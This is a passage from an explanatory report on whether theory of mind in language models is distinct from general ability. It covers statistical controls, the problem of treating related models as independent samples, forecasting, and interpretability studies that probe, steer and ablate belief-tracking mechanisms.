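= (0.80 − 0.90 × 0.88) / √((1 − 0.81) × (1 − 0.7744))

≈ 0.04

General ability alone would produce a correlation of 0.90 × 0.88 = 0.792 between theory of mind and negotiation, so almost nothing is left for theory of mind to explain. Among models of equal general ability, knowing which are better at theory of mind would hardly help us guess which negotiate better.

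This estimate is sensitive to small changes in the data. If the two social tests had correlated at 0.85 instead of 0.80, the partial correlation would have been 0.28. With a hundred models, a difference of 0.05 could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval around 0.04 runs from about −0.16 to 0.23. With twenty models, it would run from −0.42 to 0.48, which is compatible with either a substantial benefit or a substantial harm.

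An unreliable general score can inflate the partial correlation. Suppose that the correlations of 0.90 and 0.88 are with true general ability, but researchers can only measure it with a reliability of 0.81. The measured score would then correlate with theory of mind at 0.81 and with negotiation at 0.79. The partial correlation would be 0.44, even though the relation between the two social abilities hasn't changed.

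Calculating the general score from the same tests biases the result the other way. When Krakauer removed the general factor from five benchmarks, the ten remaining correlations averaged −0.24, and seven were negative. Krakauer interprets this as specialisation that the general factor had hidden. But removing a factor on which k tests load about equally leaves remainders that add up to roughly zero for every model, so a model that is above its expected level on one test has to be below it on others. The remainders will then correlate at about −1/(k − 1) on average, which is −0.25 for five tests. The arithmetic alone therefore accounts for the average, but it doesn't explain why particular pairs remained positively correlated, such as two tests of difficult mathematics and science (0.59).

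For a study of theory of mind and negotiation, the general score should therefore come from tests that include neither. Even then, controlling for that score could hide a real effect. If theory of mind made a model better at many of the general tests, that benefit would be counted as general ability. A large partial correlation also wouldn't establish why the two abilities are related. Theory of mind might improve negotiation, practice at negotiation might improve theory of mind, or training on more conversations might improve both.

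### Why models are an awkward sample

These calculations treat each model as independent evidence, like each person in a psychological study. But Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed more than 4,000 entries on a public leaderboard and point out that many are modified or merged versions of a few base models. Treating them as independent makes the results look more precise than they are and gives popular model families too much weight.

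If fifty versions of one model are good at both theory of mind and negotiation, they may all have inherited this from the same original training, so they are closer to one observation than to fifty. Researchers can reduce the problem by keeping one version of each model or by comparing models within families, but this leaves them with fewer models, and small samples are already common in this field. For example, across the eight groups of human and AI players in Sohail and colleagues' inspection game, the correlation between switching choices and earning more was 0.74, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.95.

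New models also often score so close to perfect on old tests, such as Sally-Anne stories, that their scores differ little. Researchers can restore the variation by including older models, but most of it will then come from general progress. In Krakauer's data, release date alone accounted for 47% to 72% of the variation in scores on each benchmark.

Removing the trend over time lets us compare each model with what we would expect for its release date. When Krakauer did this, the average correlation between the five benchmarks fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. So models that score higher than expected for their release date on one test tend to do so on the others, and the general factor isn't only due to newer models being better at everything. When Zhu made a similar adjustment, the general factor's share of the shared variance fell from 74.5% to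 59.6%, but the estimate is uncertain enough that there may have been no real drop.

A better sample for studying theory of mind would include only models from many developers, released within a few months of one another. These models would differ less in age, so general progress would be less likely to explain any relation between their social scores.

### Forecasting performance on a new social task

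Test scores can still help predict a model's abilities when they can't establish a cause. A developer could ask whether a new model's scores on theory of mind tests or on general tests better predict how well it will negotiate or persuade.

Zhu provides a method for answering this, which is to hide one benchmark, predict each model's score on it from the other benchmarks, and compare the predictions with the real scores. For four benchmarks of professional work, the average of the other scores explained about 77% of the variation. Using three factors instead of one average raised this to 81%. The improvement was small but statistically significant with the linear methods that predicted best. With methods based on decision trees, the single average predicted better than the three factors.

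To test theory of mind in the same way, researchers would hide the scores on a new social task and calculate

gain = error using the general score − error using the theory-of-mind score

where "error" is the average squared difference between the predicted and real scores. A positive gain would mean that theory of mind is the better guide. Researchers should also check whether using both scores is better than using the general score alone, since theory of mind could be a worse predictor by itself and still add something. They should test the predictions on model families that they didn't use to develop the forecasting method, because otherwise it could succeed by recognising relatives.

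No published analysis has done exactly this for theory of mind. The nearest equivalent is *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), which tests whether common-sense reasoning scores predict performance on other language tasks. None of the correlations remained statistically significant after controlling for model size, family and scores on other benchmarks, though there were too few models to detect a small effect. Common-sense scores did improve predictions for unfamiliar model families on some tasks, including recognising presuppositions, which are the things a sentence takes for granted. For example, "she stopped smoking" presupposes that she used to smoke.

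The result for theory of mind will probably depend on which score researchers use. If the pattern Hua and colleagues found holds more widely, scores on predicting how someone will respond should be more useful for negotiation than scores on inferring preferences. Theory-of-mind scores may also predict performance only on similar tasks, just as training on one haggling game helped with another but not with most other negotiations.

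Performance in the hidden condition of MindGames, where stock arguments rarely work, would be a good outcome to predict from test scores. If general scores predict the winners as well as theory-of-mind scores do, a theory-of-mind test won't help a developer predict how a new model will perform in such a game.

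## Whether the same parts of a network serve theory of mind and other abilities

If theory of mind is a component of negotiation, damaging a model's theory of mind should make it negotiate worse. Researchers can try this because they can read and change any number inside a neural network. So far, they have mostly measured the effects on short reading and reasoning tasks rather than on negotiation or persuasion. These experiments can still show whether a model has parts used only for reasoning about minds, or reasons about beliefs using parts that many other tasks also use.

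### Probing, steering and ablation

A language model processes text in layers. In each layer, attention heads fetch information from earlier words and neurons transform it. *Probing* means trying to read something from the resulting activations. Researchers record the activations x while the model reads many stories, note whether the character in each story holds a certain belief, and fit a simple formula:

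P(the character holds the belief) = σ(w · x + b)

Each number in w is the weight given to one activation, b is a constant, and σ converts the total to a probability between 0 and 1. If the formula works on new stories, the activations contain information about the belief, though the model may not use it.

*Steering* means adding a pattern to the activations, as Lindsey did when injecting concepts, to see whether the model's answer changes. *Ablation* means disabling part of the network, for instance by setting some activations to zero, to see what the model can no longer do.

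Ablation results can be misleading if theory of mind and negotiation both depend on a more general ability, such as keeping track of who did what, so researchers need control tasks.

| What gets worse after the ablation | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| False-belief stories only | Negotiation doesn't depend on this part |
| False-belief stories and negotiation, but not false-photograph stories | Theory of mind is a component of negotiation |
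| False-belief stories, negotiation and false-photograph stories | All three use the same general machinery |
| Everything, including grammar | The ablation did general damage |

### What the model knows and what a character believes

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) paired stories with statements and fitted probes to the attention heads of Mistral-7B, a small model, to read whether each statement was true and whether the story's character believed it. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version of the story but not in the other. The story was paired with a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk".

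Many attention heads carried information about whether the statement was true, but only a small group in the middle layers carried much about whether the character believed it. The best head revealed the truth 97.8% of the time and the character's belief 78.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Mechanist* (2026), which describes an AI system that studies how other models work, also found separate attention heads for the two perspectives. It reports that amplifying whichever heads a question called for improved the model's reasoning.

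Zhu and colleagues then steered Mistral and a second model, DeepSeek-7B, towards the pattern for "the character believes this, but it is false". They found the pattern using questions about what a character believes, then tried it on two other tasks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after steering. In the last column, a story counts as correct only if the model got both the true-belief and the false-belief version right.

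| Model and task | True belief | False belief | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, what the character believes | 95 → 85 | 33 → 66 | 31 → 58 |
| Mistral, what the character will do | 92 → 90 | 30 → 40 | 26 → 33 |
| Mistral, inferring a belief from an action | 91 → 73 | 22 → 38 | 16 → 22 |
| DeepSeek, what the character believes | 73 → 63 | 47 → 74 | 37 → 38 |
| DeepSeek, what the character will do | 77 → 75 | 48 → 57 | 31 → 37 |
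| DeepSeek, inferring a belief from an action | 64 → 57 | 50 → 57 | 29 → 28 |

Random patterns had little effect, so the models seem to use this information. Zhu and colleagues suggest that they use it for a range of social reasoning tasks. But some of the improvement came from making the models more likely to say that a character was wrong, which helps on questions about false beliefs and hurts on questions about true ones. When Mistral had to infer a belief from an action, its score fell slightly more on true beliefs than it rose on false ones.

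All three tasks also test theory of mind, as does ToMi, where the same pattern raised Mistral's score on false-belief questions from 63.8% to 71.0%. The results therefore don't show whether persuasion or moral judgement uses the same representations. Steering hardly changed Mistral's scores on grammar or on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, so it didn't make the model better or worse in general. However, the researchers didn't include a control task about outdated photographs, so the pattern might represent any outdated information.

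Probing isn't enough, as one of their results shows. When they steered Mistral along the direction a probe had used to read only the character's belief, its score on false beliefs fell from 33% to 30%. The researchers suspect that the model's much stronger representation of the truth overwhelmed the change.

### A few weights that affect more than theory of mind

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, looked for the weights (the numbers a network learns in training) that matter most for false-belief stories, leaving out those that matter most for predicting ordinary text. In each model, they replaced at most 0.005% of the weights with an average value and repeated Kosinski's tests. Llama 3 8B's average score fell from 61.7% to 49.0%, and Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 66.9% to 43.4%. Changing the same number of randomly chosen weights had almost no effect.

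These weights don't seem to serve only theory of mind, because most of the altered models also became worse at repeating a passage word for word and at answering MMLU questions. Repeating a passage doesn't require theory of mind, so losing theory of mind can't explain why the models got worse at it. The changes could have harmed both theory of mind and repetition if both depend on finding the right earlier words. If the altered models had also negotiated badly, that would have been poor evidence that negotiation relies on theory of mind.

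In one of Kosinski's tasks, altering the instruction-trained version of Llama 3 8B raised its score from 87.5% to 96.0% when a character had only a misleading label to go by, but lowered it from 41% to 17% when the character opened the container and looked inside. These scores also suggest that the altered model missed the sentence about looking inside, rather than lost the ability to predict mistaken beliefs.

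Wu and colleagues traced the effect to rotary position encoding, which many language models use to represent word order. This encoding rotates pairs of activations by an angle proportional to the word's position, so comparisons between words depend on how far apart they are. The sensitive weights acted mainly on the pairs with the strongest activations. Changing these weights diverted some of the model's attention to irrelevant places, such as commas. Jamba, a model without this kind of encoding, had no such weights, and its average score rose slightly, from 61.8% to 63.4%.

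Denghui Zhang, one of the researchers, suggests in a Stevens Institute of Technology news release that models build their "beliefs" from the patterns they use to track where words are and how they relate.

On MMLU, scores fell most in subjects such as business ethics and moral scenarios, and least in subjects such as global facts. Wu and colleagues see this as a sign that the weights matter for social reasoning. The difference could also arise because a moral scenario describes a situation the model has to keep in mind, while a factual question often needs only a remembered fact. The drops in theory-of-mind scores are probably somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers tried 25 settings for each model and reported the most damaging one.

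### How a model looks up a belief

Word order matters for beliefs because a model may store them by position. Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither can see what the other is doing. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out how Llama 3 70B answers questions such as what Carla believes the cup contains.

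The model labels each character, object and drink by its order of appearance. It stores labels meaning "second character" and "second object" next to "coffee". A question about Carla and the cup produces the same two labels. The model matches these to the stored ones to find that the answer is the second drink, then looks up what that drink was. Prakash and colleagues call each of these retrievals a *lookback*.

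The researchers tested this by copying activations from another story, in which the answer was "tea" and tea was the first drink. When they copied activations from the middle layers into the story about Bob and Carla, the model answered "beer". Beer is the first drink in Bob and Carla's story, but it is not the right answer in either story. The middle-layer activations therefore represented "the first drink" rather than "tea". Activations copied from later layers made the model answer "tea", because by then it had looked up the word.

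Little of this is specific to minds. Other researchers have found similar labels when models keep track of objects, and a program that stores values under names has to do much the same. When the story says that Carla can see Bob, the model performs another lookback, which brings what Bob did into its representation of what Carla knows. This step is the most closely related to theory of mind, but Prakash and colleagues didn't test whether the model also uses it for relations other than seeing.

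### Beliefs, photographs and computer code

*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, November 2026) compared false beliefs directly with other kinds of outdated information. In one story, Alice drives past a taco truck on Elm Avenue, and after she leaves, the owner moves it to Juniper Lane. In the matching story, someone photographs the truck before it moves.

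The third version was a short Python program. If `a` is a list, `b = a.copy()` makes a separate copy, which keeps its old contents when `a` changes. `b = a` only gives the list a second name, so `b` changes along with `a`. The copy is like Alice's belief, since nothing updates it.

The researchers swapped the output of each of the 1,920 attention heads in Qwen2.5-14B between matched prompts and measured how much the answer shifted. Heads in the middle layers responded to whether the belief, the photograph or the code's copy was out of date. Heads in later layers then retrieved either the old value or the new one. Mostly the same heads mattered for detecting outdated information in all three tasks, and their effects correlated at 0.76 between beliefs and photographs and at 0.87 between beliefs and code.

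Next, the researchers steered the 22 heads most involved in detecting outdated beliefs with patterns from each task. The table shows how far each pattern moved the answers, as a percentage of the effect of the task's own pattern.

| Source of the pattern | Belief stories | Photograph stories | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100 | 68 | 36 |
| Photographs | 111 | 100 | 39 |
| Code | 75 | 23 | 100 |

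A pattern from stories about photographs changed Qwen's answers about beliefs slightly more than the pattern from stories about beliefs did. This is strong evidence that Qwen detects false beliefs largely with mechanisms that aren't specific to minds. The smaller numbers suggest that Qwen doesn't handle the three tasks in exactly the same way. Sahin and colleagues also point out that other parts of the network could be specific to beliefs, and that they tested only first-order beliefs in three simple story templates.

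If theory of mind consists of general machinery, a common cause is more plausible, because better tracking of outdated information would help with false-belief stories, programming and many other tasks. But theory of mind could still be a component of negotiation, because a model could use general machinery to work out what a buyer believes, then base its offer on the result.

### Looking for theory-of-mind units

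Neuroscientists locate the brain regions involved in theory of mind by comparing people's brain activity as they read false-belief stories and false-photograph stories. One region, toward the back of the brain's right side, responds much more to the false-belief stories. AI researchers have borrowed this method, which they call a *localizer*. They find the units in a network whose activations differ most between the two kinds of story, then set those activations to zero.

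In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tried this on eleven language models, with ten stories of each kind. Disabling the 1% of units that responded most to beliefs harmed theory of mind no more than disabling random units or the least responsive ones. On all three theory-of-mind tests, disabling units that the researchers found by comparing hard and easy arithmetic did more damage.

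Sahin and colleagues' results may explain this failure. If a model uses the same parts of its network for beliefs and photographs, subtracting one from the other removes what the researchers were looking for. Jamaa and colleagues' own suggested explanation is that their stories were too limited.

Tsvilodub and colleagues had more success when they tested 20 models with 1,400 new examples, which also covered economic games, irony and moral responsibility. Disabling the units they found made the models worse at both theory of mind and pragmatics, but not clearly worse at basic language tasks. They consider this suggestive evidence that the two abilities share mechanisms.

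Most of the damage wasn't specific to those units, though. On the scale of the study's statistical model, disabling them lowered theory-of-mind performance by 0.25, only 0.06 more than disabling the least responsive units. Three of the eight localizers accounted for most of this difference. Disabling the units found with two of those three also harmed entity tracking (following where things are as they move) about as much as theory of mind. We would expect this if theory of mind and pragmatics both depend on general record-keeping.

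The best evidence that parts of a network specialise in social reasoning comes from *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026), which studied 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task, the researchers wrote pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, estimated how much each neuron contributed to the difference, and selected the 0.1% that contributed most. Two tasks of the same type shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks of different types. They then disabled the neurons selected for one task and tested the models on the others.

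| Neurons disabled | Drop in accuracy on tasks of the same type (%) | Drop on other types (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | under 0.5 |
| Mathematics, logic and code | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Social tasks evidently share something that other tasks mostly don't need. Shared vocabulary is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because GPT-2, an early model, represents the meanings of social and physical words but can't solve the reasoning problems, and it did not have separate sets of neurons for social and physical reasoning.

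But the effect within social reasoning was the smallest of the four, as we might expect if theory of mind is a family of loosely related skills. The tasks may also share a need for knowledge about people rather than for reasoning about beliefs. In one example, the model has to recognise that someone will be angry if a colleague takes credit for their work.

Han et al. and Sahin et al. may both be right, because they examined different parts of the network. Attention heads move information between words, and a model may use the same heads to track beliefs, photographs and variables. Neurons process the information at each word, and some of them may specialise in what people feel and do. Han et al.'s physical tasks, such as judging whether a calm lake reflects sunlight, also don't involve outdated information, so they are a poor control for false-belief stories.

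A better test would be to disable Han's social neurons in a model that negotiates well, then measure how well it negotiates and answers questions about outdated photographs. If only the negotiating got worse, negotiation would depend on something social. Researchers would still have to find out whether disabling the neurons had impaired the model's ability to track its partner's beliefs or removed information about how people usually react to a low offer.
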